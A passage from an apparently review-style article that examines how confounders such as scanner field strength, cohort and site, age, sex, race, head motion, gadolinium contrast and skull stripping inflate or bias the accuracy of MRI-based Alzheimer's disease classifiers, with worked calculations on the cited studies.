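Bhat and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with a shortcut, because 38.6% of the people with AD in the training data had 1.5 T scans, compared with 20.7% of the controls. Alternatively, 1.5 T images may be noisier, which would make the disease harder to see. The two explanations predict different errors. If the shortcut adds the same amount to the score of everyone scanned at 1.5 T, more controls and more patients will cross the threshold, but the AUC among 1.5 T scans will stay the same. Noise would scramble the order of the scores and lower the AUC, and it should cause the network to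 miss patients as well as misclassify controls as having AD.

The results show signs of both noise and a shift in the scores. The lower AUC at 1.5 T can't come from a constant addition to the scores, but noise alone does not easily explain why the network labeled more than half of the controls as patients. Sensitivity at each field strength would help separate the two effects, and it can be estimated roughly. If the scores of patients and controls follow bell curves of equal width, the AUCs and false-alarm rates in the table imply a sensitivity of about 78% at 1.5 T and 57% at 3 T. Their average, 68%, is not far from the 63.2% that Bhat and colleagues report for all patients together. By this estimate, the network labeled both patients and controls as ill more often at 1.5 T, as expected from a shift in the scores.

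However, an AUC from only 24 patients and 37 controls has a margin of error of roughly ±0.14, so the difference in AUC between the field strengths could be chance. The difference in false alarms, about 19 of 37 controls against 13 of 92, is much too large to be chance, although the rate at 1.5 T varied considerably between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

A stronger network reduced the problem without removing it. The baseline's early layers had been trained on other medical images and then kept fixed. Bhat and colleagues replaced it with the whole-brain CNN of Wen and colleagues and trained all its layers, which raised the overall AUC to 0.881. False alarms fell to 33.3% at 1.5 T and 8.7% at 3 T. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the fixed layers made the first network rely more on scanner-related features. That may be right, but the ratio between the two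 rates hardly changed (3.7 before, 3.8 after), so the second network may just be better overall. Fourteen of the 15 methods in their comparison had more false alarms at 1.5 T than at 3 T, including PANDA, which uses cognitive scores and other data during training to reduce the gap. Nearly all the methods were tested on the same 37 controls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than results from separate groups would be.

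Those 37 people might also differ from the other controls in ways unrelated to the images. They may have been older if they joined ADNI in its first phase. Controls averaged 74.7 years old in *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease*, whose sample ends with the second phase, and 73.0 in Bhat and colleagues' sample, which includes the third. Older controls have smaller brains on average, so a network that relied only on tissue loss would wrongly classify more of them as having Alzheimer's.

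### Is image quality enough to explain the difference?

*Reproducible evaluation* reports results for a much simpler classifier, a linear support vector machine, which gives every voxel or brain region a weight and adds up the weighted values. Its balanced accuracy, shown in the table, was higher at 3 T in every task, and the paper attributes this to the stronger signal.

| Task | Voxels, 1.5 T | Voxels, 3 T | Regions, 1.5 T | Regions, 3 T |
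|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD against CN | 85% | 88% | 84% | 85% |
| pMCI against CN | 73% | 74% | 77% | 78% |
| pMCI against sMCI | 60% | 66% | 62% | 71% |

The change in recruitment fits these results better than noise, which can't be the whole explanation. Noise should also make pMCI harder to tell from healthy controls, but the gap there is only one point, compared with six to nine points for the comparison between the two MCI groups. In the first phase, people with stable MCI were already fairly impaired and probably resembled those who later progressed. After 2010, the stable group also included people with early MCI, who are easier to tell apart from people about to develop dementia. The 3 T task may therefore have been easier because of the participants.

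The pooled result is further, though weak, evidence that the classifier leans towards pMCI at 1.5 T and towards sMCI at 3 T. With measurements of brain regions, its balanced accuracy for pMCI against sMCI was 70% across both field strengths, almost as high as the 71% at 3 T alone and well above the 62% at 1.5 T. A classifier with this bias would produce that pattern, but so would an unbiased one if most of the scans came from 3 T machines.

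Other evidence suggests that 1.5 T scans are good enough for classification. The review *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor* (2018) describes work by Schmitter and colleagues (2015), who classified scans from both field strengths and reported 88.3% accuracy for AD against controls and about 69% for predicting progression from MCI. Accuracy was similar when they used the 1.5 T and 3 T scans separately, whereas the 1.5 T results should have been clearly worse if the lower field strength made the disease much harder to detect.

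Given these results, poor image quality is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in false alarms. A shift in the scores is a more likely explanation, but the imbalance in the training data need not be the cause. Blurred boundaries between tissues might resemble a thinner cortex and so shift the scores of any network, even one trained on equal numbers of patients and controls from each type of scanner.

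ADNI has the data for a cleaner comparison. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2021) selected 151 participants who had 1.5 T and 3 T scans at the same time, to train a network that improves 1.5 T images. Each pair of scans shows the same brain at the same age and with the same diagnosis, so any difference between a classifier's two scores must come from the scans. Comparing a network trained on ADNI's usual mix of scans with one trained on a balanced mix would show how much of that difference the first network had learned from the imbalance.

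### Recognising a dataset from brain measurements

Field strength is the easiest scanner property to look up, but Wachinger and colleagues asked how much information a scan carries in total about its origin. Their experiment, *Name That Dataset*, is based on a 2011 test that used collections of ordinary photographs. They gathered scans of 35,320 people from 17 studies, including ADNI, AIBL and OASIS, and reduced the two largest studies to about 1,500 people each to keep them from dominating. A program then had to name the study each scan came from.

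The program's input was 55 volumes and 70 measurements of cortical thickness, which standard software had calculated for each brain, rather than the images themselves. In principle, these measurements should depend on the person and not on the scanner. The classifier was a random forest, which combined the votes of 500 decision trees. Wachinger and colleagues mainly used healthy participants, so that the diseases studied in each dataset would not reveal which dataset a person came from, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

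Trained on 70% of the data, the program identified the correct study for 71.5% of the remaining scans. Chance accuracy would be 5.9% if the 17 datasets were equally large, and is 7.8% given their actual sizes. Part of the program's accuracy comes from differences between participants, because some studies recruited children and others pensioners. A program given only each person's age and sex reached 37.9%. Wachinger and colleagues suggest differences in measurement and confounding as explanations for the remaining 34 points. Some of that gap could still reflect the participants, since age and sex leave out education, ancestry and health.

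The pattern of errors supports a role for both. The program rarely misidentified scans from the Human Connectome Project, which used one site, one protocol and strict admission criteria. It more often confused studies whose participants were similar, such as those of children and adolescents. It could usually tell apart the two releases of ABIDE, a large autism collection, even though their participants cover similar ages.

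This matters for AD because many researchers consider measured volumes safer inputs than raw images. Image grain and contrast can't directly affect a classifier given only hippocampal volume, but they can affect the software that outlines the hippocampus, causing errors in the measured volume. The clue is probably weaker in a handful of volumes than in the experiment's 125 measurements or the millions of voxels given to a CNN.

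Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, also trained a model to identify the site of a scan, using a CNN and whole scans. Their 1,880 T1-weighted scans came from 41 sites in 12 studies. The scans were of people with Parkinson's disease (46%) or healthy participants (54%), so the results apply to AD only by analogy. They removed the skull from the images, aligned the brains to a template, and trained the network on 80% of the scans from each site. The network identified the correct site for 85% of the remaining scans.

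Souza and colleagues also tried two ways of hiding the site. The first, histogram matching, changes the brightness values of each scan so that their overall distribution matches that of a reference image. Accuracy stayed at 85%. The second method discarded brightness. When software warps a brain to fit a template, it stretches some places and squeezes others, and they gave the network only a map of these changes in volume. It still identified the correct site for 54% of the scans and identified 18 sites without error.

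As a check, they shuffled all the scans into ten artificial sites, and accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance level, so a flaw in the procedure did not explain the network's success. Chance level is harder to state for the 41 real sites because they differ in size, but it must be far below 85%.

The network may have identified sites by their participants' anatomy rather than by their scanners, since sites differed in the age and health of their participants and the maps of volume changes mostly describe anatomy. In a statistical analysis, both scanner type and disease status contributed to the results of all three networks, and age contributed to those of the network trained on the maps. That network also confused sites within the same study more often than sites from different studies, which is consistent with either shared protocols or shared admission criteria. If one site supplied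 mostly patients, a disease classifier that can identify the site can use it as a clue to the diagnosis, whatever features it uses to identify the site.

Neither experiment shows that an AD classifier uses this information. Site information always helps a network trained to identify sites, but it helps one trained on diagnoses only to the extent that site and diagnosis are correlated. ADNI recruited patients and controls at the same sites under a common protocol, which limits this benefit. Pooling datasets can even lower accuracy. In *Reproducible evaluation*, adding AIBL scans to the ADNI training data made no real difference, but adding OASIS as well gave worse results than ADNI alone, probably because OASIS uses different scan settings and a different definition of AD.

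### Patients and controls from different cohorts

Scan source and diagnosis are completely confounded when all patients come from one cohort and all controls from another. This can happen when a team combines scans of patients from its own clinic with a public collection of scans from healthy volunteers. Identifying the cohort then also identifies the diagnosis, so a network that recognises the source of 95% of scans in each cohort has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, even if it can't detect AD.

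Splitting the data by person does not reveal the problem. In a clinic, the network's results depend on which cohort the local scans resemble. If they resemble the patient cohort's scans, the network will classify about 95% of people as ill, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 5%. If they resemble the control cohort's scans, it will miss nearly everyone with the disease. The balanced accuracy is 50% in both cases.

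Including a few controls from the patients' cohort does not solve the problem, as the datasets in *Name That Dataset* illustrate. That collection includes 1,682 people from ADNI. The researchers count 1,144 of them as diseased, which leaves 538 healthy controls. Suppose a team adds the 561 people from IXI, a British collection without patients, to the control group. A rule that labels every ADNI participant ill and everyone else healthy would then have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 51%, for a balanced accuracy of 75.5%. If the team also adds three more cohorts without patients, the Human Connectome Project, the Genomic Superstruct Project and CORR, it has 5,251 controls, 4,713 of them from outside ADNI. The rule's specificity rises to 89.8% and its balanced accuracy to 94.9%.

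Many papers present about that level of performance as success, yet it requires no information about AD. Each added cohort enlarges the dataset but also makes the shortcut more effective. Age differences would add to the problem, since participants average 73.6 years in ADNI, 48.6 in IXI and 21.5 in the Genomic Superstruct Project.

The team could detect the failure in its own data by calculating the rule's specificity for the ADNI controls alone, which is 0%. When the patients' cohort contains no controls, this calculation is impossible, and statistical correction doesn't solve the problem either. Methods such as ComBat estimate the difference between scanners or cohorts and subtract it, but here that difference includes the effects of the disease, and the dataset has no participants who could be used to separate the two. The team would need to scan some healthy people on the machines it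 used for its patients.

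## Age, sex and race differences between diagnosis groups

Healthy brains shrink with age, partly in the same places that shrink in AD. *Age Correction in Dementia* (Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller, 2011) found that older ADNI controls had less grey matter than younger ones in the hippocampus, the temporal lobes and the cingulate cortex, a fold on the inner side of each hemisphere. The paper also cites a program by Franke and colleagues that estimates age from a T1-weighted scan. Its estimates for people with mild AD were about ten years too high.

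Suppose a classifier used only this apparent age and labelled everyone whose brain looked 80 or older as a patient. It would miss a 66-year-old with AD whose brain looks 76, and misclassify a healthy 82-year-old.

Real classifiers make the same kind of error. *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer's Disease* (Falahati, Ferreira and colleagues, 2015) trained a conventional classifier on 55 measurements of brain volume and cortical thickness from 297 people with AD and 340 controls. The groups had almost the same average age (75.7 and 75.0 years), but the 54 patients the classifier missed averaged 73.3 years, and the 31 controls it labelled as patients averaged 79.1. Similarly, people with MCI who stayed stable despite a prediction of AD averaged 77.0 years, while those whose progression it missed averaged 73.1.

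Newer methods may still perform unevenly across age groups. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) reports a gap of 16 percentage points between age groups in the share of false alarms. The paper describes the method's performance as comparable across age groups, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that large. The gap in sensitivity was 19 points, but with a standard deviation of 22 points, it could easily be due to chance.

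The young patients whom classifiers miss do not necessarily have milder disease. Dukart and colleagues compared their 25 youngest patients, who averaged 69 years, with a control group that averaged 76, and found no region where the patients had significantly less grey matter. Compared with controls of their own age, however, the youngest patients had more extensive tissue loss than the middle or oldest age groups of patients. The first comparison hid this loss because the older controls had also lost tissue through ageing.

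Patients and controls were about the same age in both studies, so a classifier could not improve its accuracy by estimating age. The spread of ages within each group only made the disease harder to detect. When Falahati and colleagues adjusted their measurements for age, the age difference between missed patients and false alarms disappeared and accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.2%. If patients are older than controls on average, age also helps the classifier tell the groups apart, which raises accuracy.

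### What age alone can predict

In the ADNI sample of Bhat and colleagues, people with AD had a mean age of 75.6 years (SD 7.8) and controls had a mean age of 73.0 (SD 7.3). If age is normally distributed in both groups, the age difference between a random patient and a random control is also normally distributed, with a mean of 2.6 years and a standard deviation of √(7.8² + 7.3²), or about 10.7 years. The probability that the patient is older is Φ(2.6 / 10.7), or about 0.60, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is also the AUC for age alone. Labelling everyone over 74.3 as a patient would have a sensitivity and specificity of about 57% each.

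Sex predicts the diagnosis about as well as field strength does in this sample. Men make up 165 of the 297 people with AD, and women 416 of the 724 controls, so a rule that labels every man a patient and every woman a control has a balanced accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 59.4% for the rule based on field strength. If age, sex and field strength are independent within each diagnosis group, a program that combined them would have an AUC of roughly 0.66 without using any anatomy.

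The gain a classifier gets from an age gap depends on how the network uses age, so an AUC of 0.60 for age alone doesn't imply a ten-point gain. If a network that correctly adjusts for age when assessing tissue loss has an AUC of 0.85, also using age as a separate clue would raise its AUC only to about 0.86, because a weak clue adds little to a strong one.

The gain is larger for a network that can't distinguish ageing from disease. Suppose again that a classifier uses only apparent age, that AD adds ten years to it, and that each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of five years. If the two groups had the age spreads of this ADNI sample but the same average age, the classifier's AUC would be 0.78. The actual gap of 2.6 years between the averages raises that to 0.84. If patients were compared only with controls of exactly the same age, the AUC would be 0.92, so in this example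 the spread of ages lowers the AUC by more than the gap raises it.

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures the effect of age confounding on a different task, recognising high alcohol consumption from T1-weighted scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. One network was trained on data resampled to create a strong artificial link between age and drinking. On test data without that link, its AUC was about 0.62, compared with about 0.70 for a network trained on age-balanced data. The first network had learned to use age in place of other features, so it performed worse once age no longer helped. In ADNI, *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) reports that an uncorrected vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, used age and sex when classifying AD, MCI and controls.

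OASIS-1, the first OASIS release, has a much larger age gap between patients and controls. According to the OASIS fact sheet, *Cross-Sectional Data Across the Adult Lifespan* (2007), the 100 people with AD average 76.8 years and the 316 controls 45.1. No patient is under 60, but 218 controls are. Wachinger and colleagues give an average age of 52.8 years for all participants, with a standard deviation of 25.1, compared with 7.2 for ADNI.

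A rule that labels everyone aged 60 or over as a patient therefore has a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 69% and a balanced accuracy of 84.5%. Its specificity is 0% among the 98 older controls, the only ones who resemble visitors to a memory clinic. The table compares how well age alone predicts diagnosis in the whole release, in its older participants and in the ADNI sample. The OASIS-1 figures count two people from the same decade as a tie.

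| Sample | Mean age, AD | Mean age, controls | AUC of age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues, ADNI | 75.6 | 73.0 | 0.60 |
| OASIS-1, everyone | 76.8 | 45.1 | 0.85 |
| OASIS-1, aged 60 and over | 76.8 | 75.9 | 0.52 |

The gap comes from how the researchers assembled the collection. *Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS)* (Marcus, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reports that they recruited the young and middle-aged participants from the Washington University community and the older ones through its Alzheimer's research centre. Only people aged 60 or over had a full clinical assessment for dementia. The younger ones answered questions about their medical history.

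Excluding younger controls nearly removes the problem. *Alteration of the corpus callosum in patients with Alzheimer’s disease*, a deep-learning study, excluded everyone under 60 for this reason, and Wen and colleagues set the limit at 62. The Kaggle collection that Sifat and colleagues traced to OASIS has 285 people labelled non-demented. OASIS-1 contains only 98 controls aged 60 or over, so if all these people come from that release, at least 187 were younger. A network trained on the collection could distinguish most of the non-demented people from the patients by detecting that their brains are young.

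### Is age a legitimate clue?

People disagree about whether a classifier should ignore age. Age is a real risk factor for dementia. *Prevalence of dementia in the United States*, a nationally representative study, found dementia in 5.0% of people aged 71–79 and 37.4% of those aged 90 and over. A doctor would consider a patient's age, and a program that estimates the patient's risk has good reason to do the same.

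In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-ray networks that missed disease in younger patients and over-diagnosed it in older ones. They treat age as a shortcut in that setting, but warn that forcing a network to ignore age altogether may discard clinically useful information. In brain scans, normal tissue loss differs between a 60-year-old and a 90-year-old, so a network needs some information about age to judge whether a hippocampus is abnormally small.

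The case against counting age as part of a scan's accuracy is that the doctor already knows the patient's age. If age alone has an AUC of 0.85, as in OASIS-1, a network with an AUC of 0.87 adds very little. A doctor may also count age twice, by raising the estimate for an 85-year-old with a high score without knowing that the score already reflects age.

The two positions are compatible if the purpose is clear. A risk model can use age if its developers include it as an explicit input and compare the full model with one that uses only age. Claims about what the scan shows should be based on how much the full model outperforms the age-only model.

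Even a risk model needs the right relationship between age and disease, and research cohorts don't provide it. In OASIS-1, 58% of participants in their seventies have AD, compared with 38% of those aged 90 or over. In the American population, dementia becomes much more common between those ages, so a network that learned the OASIS-1 pattern would lower its estimate for the people at highest risk. The pattern comes from how the cohort was recruited, so the fact that age is a risk factor does not justify using it.

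### Recognising sex and race from a scan

Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, tested whether networks can recognise a participant's sex and race, and whether they use this information to diagnose AD. They used scans from ADNI, OASIS-3 (a later OASIS release) and the Human Connectome Project, removed the skull from the images, and split the data by person. They trained a CNN (ResNet50) and a vision transformer (SwinTransformer).

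They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a group that the network finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. A perfect score is 1. In ADNI, the scores were 0.87–0.91 for women and 0.89–0.93 for men, and the other cohorts gave similar results. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* reports an average accuracy above 90% for predicting sex in two phases of ADNI. Head size is one likely clue, since Marcus and colleagues found that the volume inside the skull differs strongly between the sexes at every age.

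The race analysis included only Black and White participants because the cohorts had too few people of other races. F1 scores were 0.97–0.99 for White participants and 0.77–0.93 for Black participants. A high score for the White group is easy to get when most participants are White. In the ADNI test set, which had 132 White and 17 Black people, labelling everyone White would score 0.94 for the White group and 0 for the Black group. The networks' scores of 0.77 and 0.81 for the Black group there therefore show that they could recognise race to some extent. With only 17 Black people, however, each one changes the share correctly identified by about six percentage points. Achara and colleagues also did not balance the groups by scanner or site, so part of the result could come from differences in where Black and White participants were scanned.

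### Reversing the imbalance between training and testing

A diagnostic network may be able to recognise sex without using it to make a diagnosis. To test whether networks use it, Achara and colleagues built ADNI training sets in which sex predicted the diagnosis, and test sets in which the relationship was reversed. Suppose 80% of the patients but only 20% of the controls in a training set are women. A network that labels every woman a patient and every man a control is right for 80% of people in a test set with the same proportions, but for only 20% when the proportions are reversed. A network that relies on anatomy should do about equally well on both test sets.

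Researchers made two datasets biased by sex and one biased by race. They compared networks trained on these datasets with baseline networks, whose training and test sets had the same mix of sexes. The ratio of patients to controls was the same throughout.

Training on either sex-biased dataset markedly lowered performance, and the F1 score fell further for Alzheimer's disease than for cognitively normal participants. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. Performance dropped less with the race-biased dataset, but there were too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance or a second biased dataset.

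Either a shortcut or a lack of examples could explain this pattern. If a training set contains few men with AD, a network may recognise AD poorly in men even if it never uses sex as a clue. Achara and colleagues raise this possibility for the SwinTransformer's poor results on Black people with AD, and it also applies to the sex experiment.

To look for more direct evidence of a shortcut, the researchers used GradCAM, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. They ranked brain regions by importance for the baseline, the biased and the sex- or race-recognition networks. Then they subtracted the baseline ranks from each of the other two sets and correlated the differences. A high correlation would mean that the bias had made the network rely more on regions that reveal sex or race.

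| Biased dataset | Correlation, ResNet50 | Correlation, SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, first version | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second version | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Most of these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because subtracting the same baseline from two sets of ranks would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the differences even if all three sets were unrelated. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to allow for this. In the first sex-biased dataset, the correlations passed the test for both networks, and in the second they passed for neither. For race, only the SwinTransformer's correlation passed, and it was close to zero. There is therefore fairly good evidence of a sex shortcut in one dataset, but only weak evidence of a race shortcut.

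The experiment is also weak evidence of how much sex inflates ordinary ADNI results. Achara and colleagues created the imbalance on purpose, whereas in the sample of Bhat and colleagues, sex alone predicts diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of only 56.5%. The result matters more for teams that build datasets from several sources, where the share of women may differ more between patients and controls.

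### Unequal accuracy for women and men

A classifier can work better for one group than another even when its overall score isn't inflated. For *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) selected 306 controls and 126 people with AD from ADNI. Each diagnosis group had equal numbers of women and men, ages were similar, and all scans came from 3 T machines, so neither sex nor field strength could predict the diagnosis. The researchers repeated the selection and the subject-level split ten times and trained a CNN five times on each version.

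| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

If the classifier used sex as a shortcut, it would have higher sensitivity but lower specificity for one sex, as with field strength. Here, both sensitivity and specificity were higher for women. Changing the threshold would not remove the difference, because the ROC curves for the two sexes do not cross.

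Klingenberg and colleagues conclude that an imbalance in the training data can't explain the gap. They report a probability of about two in a million that chance would produce the 8.5-point difference in balanced accuracy, but this calculation treats the 50 trained networks as independent, even though they all used people from the same small pool. Any one version included about 63 patients of each sex. At that sample size, the difference has a standard error of roughly four points, so it is probably real but much less certain than the published probability implies.

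It is unclear why the network detected AD less well in men. Two of three clinical scales showed no difference in severity between female and male patients, and the third suggested slightly worse symptoms in men, which should have made their disease easier to detect. Klingenberg and colleagues propose that men tolerate more Alzheimer's damage before symptoms appear, so more of the men labelled healthy would already have affected brains. Men may also have more vascular disease or more varied forms of AD. Consistent with more varied forms, the importance of individual brain regions to the network varied 10–30% more between male patients than between female patients. *Relationship of sex differences in cortical thickness and memory* offers another possible explanation. In ADNI data, men's cortex was thinner at each successive stage from normal cognition to AD, while women's stayed more stable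 until MCI and was then much thinner in AD.

Petersen and colleagues varied the share of women in the training data to see whether each sex benefits from more examples of that sex. They trained CNNs on sets of 379 people from ADNI with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, and kept the share of people with AD at 34.1%. Each test set for AD against CN had 25 women and 25 men from each diagnosis group, and they tested every network on the 514 people with MCI as well.

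A higher proportion of women in the training data generally improved the CNNs for both sexes, but the effect was statistically significant only in the MCI group, where AUC rose for men and accuracy rose for both sexes. The proportion did not affect the simpler model, which used age and three brain volumes. Petersen and colleagues suggest that women with AD make better training examples because the disease progresses faster in them. But they also suggest that women are diagnosed at an earlier stage, which should make the damage on their scans harder to see. A change in the proportion of 1.5 T scans could also explain the improvement, since the study did not hold field strength constant as the proportion of women changed.

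Age had a more predictable effect. When Petersen and colleagues varied the share of people aged 73 or younger in the training data, all the significant results showed better accuracy for younger people as that share increased. Raising the share from none to all improved accuracy for younger people by about seven points when the simpler model classified AD against CN, and by eight points when the CNN performed the MCI task.

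Some classifiers are no more accurate for women than for men. Falahati and colleagues trained one that made errors at nearly the same rate in both sexes when telling AD from CN. Among people with stable MCI, it wrongly predicted AD for 47% of women and 34% of men, or 50% and 30% after they adjusted for age. For this comparison, they followed most of these people for only 12 months, so some of the women may have been in an early stage of AD. Whether a classifier is more accurate for women or men thus seems to depend on the model and the task, and a team can't infer it from the balance of the sexes in its training data.

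## Image quality, contrast agent and image preparation

Brain images from the same scanner can differ for reasons other than anatomy, even between two people of the same age and sex. One person may move during the scan or receive an injection of contrast agent, which brightens parts of the image. The software that prepares the scans may also trace the edge of one brain less accurately than the other. Any of these differences can become a confounder.

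### Movement during the scan

The scanner computes a T1-weighted image from measurements taken over several minutes. If the head moves during that time, the measurements become inconsistent, which blurs edges and adds faint ripples to the image. Backhausen, Herting and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Control of Structural MRI Images Applied Using FreeSurfer*, note that several studies of children and adults found that motion lowered measured grey matter volume and thickness. A healthy person who moves during the scan can therefore seem to have some of the tissue loss expected in Alzheimer's disease.

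If patients move more than controls during scanning, a network can use the resulting blur as a clue, or it can rely on tissue loss that the blur exaggerates. Either way, it will tend to label people who move more as patients, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity among them. A shortcut based on field strength has the same effect among people scanned at 1.5 T.

There is little direct evidence that people with AD move more than controls. Gilmore, Buser and Hanson (2021) write in *Variations in structural MRI quality significantly impact commonly used measures* that patient groups in general move more on average than controls. *A Winding Road*, a small study, compared people with AD and controls using functional MRI, which takes a rapid series of images and so records movement. The average change in signal from one image to the next was 1.00 in patients and 0.82 in controls, a difference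 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Two of the six measures of how far the head had shifted or turned by the end came close to significance (p = 0.05 and 0.06). A study this small could have detected only a large difference, so a moderate one remains possible.

Matching patients and controls on age removes part of the confounding from head motion. Savalia, Agres and colleagues (2016), in *Motion‐related artifacts in structural brain images*, analysed 266 healthy adults aged 20 to 89 and found that older people moved more. Each person also moved by a similar amount in different scans, so adding repeat scans of the same people would not remove the effect. Teo, Saffari and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of MRI head motion indicators in 40,969 subjects*, found that a body mass index ten points higher was associated with 51% more motion among UK Biobank participants. People with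 AD often lose weight, which could make them move less than controls.

Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, matched 854 people with various kinds of dementia to 854 controls by site, age and sex. Their CNNs had an AUC of 0.908. The matching makes scanner differences and age-related motion unlikely explanations for that result, but it does not control for motion caused by the illness.

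### Contrast agent in hospital scans

Doctors sometimes inject a contrast agent containing gadolinium, which makes blood vessels and many tumours look bright on a T1-weighted scan. In *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* (2024), Bottani, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues explain that doctors use scans with gadolinium to study lesions such as tumours and scans without it to study neurodegenerative diseases. They warn that such a link between scan type and disease would create bias. In a hospital archive, a scan without contrast may therefore indicate that the doctor suspected dementia.

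In *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023), Bottani, Burgos and colleagues studied how an imbalance in contrast injection and image quality in the training data affected the results. They used scans from a data warehouse shared by the 39 public hospitals in the Paris area, and selected patients by the International Classification of Diseases codes in their hospital records. The warehouse holds more than 200,000 three-dimensional T1-weighted brain scans from these 39 hospitals, according to Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024) in *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*.

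These two confounders raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. The researchers describe the performance after removing the bias as "very poor". With or without the bias, the classifiers did considerably worse on the hospital scans than on ADNI scans.

A 34-point difference between groups in the use of contrast agent could produce a gain of this size. Suppose 10% of people with dementia and 44% of the other patients received contrast agent. A rule that labels every scan without contrast as dementia would have a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 44% and a balanced accuracy of 67%, which is 17 points above chance. In general, a yes-or-no clue can raise balanced accuracy above chance by half the difference between the two groups.

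A network would have to recognise the contrast agent from the image, which is fairly easy. *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images* (2021), which uses scans from the same warehouse, describes a CNN that recognises gadolinium with a balanced accuracy above 90% and low-quality scans with a balanced accuracy above 80%. Loizillon and colleagues later raised the figure for low-quality scans to more than 87%. If a network detected contrast with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the rule in the example would still have a balanced accuracy of 63.6%, losing only about a fifth of the gain.

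Image quality is harder to define than the presence of contrast agent. In the Paris scans, raters graded each image from 0 to 2 for motion, noise and poor contrast between tissues. A scan counted as low quality if any grade was 2, and as good only if all three were 0. People with dementia could have more low-quality scans because they move more, or because of the equipment and scan settings at the hospitals that treat them.

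Gadolinium strongly affects image quality, so a team that balances the groups for one should check that they are still balanced for the other. Selecting scans by the gadolinium use recorded in their files may not work, since *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images* found these records unreliable.

Using brain measurements instead of images doesn't fully avoid the problem. Researchers have mostly used scans without gadolinium contrast to validate the software that measures grey and white matter. Bottani, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues compared scans taken with and without contrast in the same session for 307 patients, and found that the contrast agent changes the measured volumes. Running a dementia classifier on each pair of scans would show how much the injection alone changes its score.

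The 17-point figure applies to classifiers trained on hospital archives, where everyone had a medical reason for a scan and that reason influenced how the scan was made. It does not apply to studies that use only ADNI, which scans patients and controls under one research protocol. Image quality may also not be the only cause of the lower accuracy on hospital scans, since diagnostic codes are less precise labels than research diagnoses and hospital patients without dementia may have other brain diseases.

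### Eight versions of the same scans

Image preparation can introduce a difference between patients and controls even when every scan follows the same protocol. Skull-stripping software estimates where the brain's surface is and sets every voxel outside it to zero, which leaves the brain on a black background with a sharp new edge. The position of that edge depends on the program. AD widens the fluid-filled gap between brain and skull and deepens the grooves in the cortex, so a program might more often cut away too much or too little in patients than in controls.

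Tinauer and colleagues tested what a CNN learns from scans prepared in this way. They used only 3 T scans from ADNI's second phase with nearly identical voxel sizes, so field strength could not predict the diagnosis. They selected 990 scans of 159 people with AD and 990 of 201 controls, matched on sex and age (average 75.3 years for patients and 75.1 for controls). They split the data by subject, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing.

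The researchers evened out the brightness of each scan, warped the brain to fit a standard template, and made a second copy without the skull. To remove the contrast between grey and white matter, they also converted both copies to black-and-white images, in which a voxel is white if it is brighter than a set fraction of the typical brightness of white matter. They used three thresholds (13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25%), which gave eight versions of every scan.

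They trained a network of the same design on each version. It had 0.3 million adjustable weights instead of the 42 million in the network they started from, which would probably have overfitted. They repeated the training with ten random divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights, and left out runs in which training failed. The table shows the average results.

| Version | Skull | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
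|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brightness range | Kept | 71.1% | 67.5% | 74.8% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | Kept | 62.5% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | Kept | 72.7% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | Kept | 78.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Full brightness range | Removed | 81.6% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | Removed | 78.1% | 76.8% | 79.4% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | Removed | 79.6% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
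| Black and white, 41.25% | Removed | 81.6% | 79.7% | 83.5% |

Removing the skull from scans with the full range of brightness raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Sensitivity rose by about 14 points and specificity by about 7, so the main benefit was fewer missed patients. Reducing the stripped scans to black and white then lowered performance little or not at all.

Accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 81.6% across the eight versions, so the abstract's description of performance as stable fits the four skull-stripped versions but not all eight. Tinauer and colleagues compared each of the other versions with the skull-stripped scans at full brightness, run by run, and 120 of 600 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Of these, 100 involved the three least accurate versions, all of which kept the skull, and 20 involved the three skull-stripped black-and-white versions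 or the whole-head version with the highest threshold.

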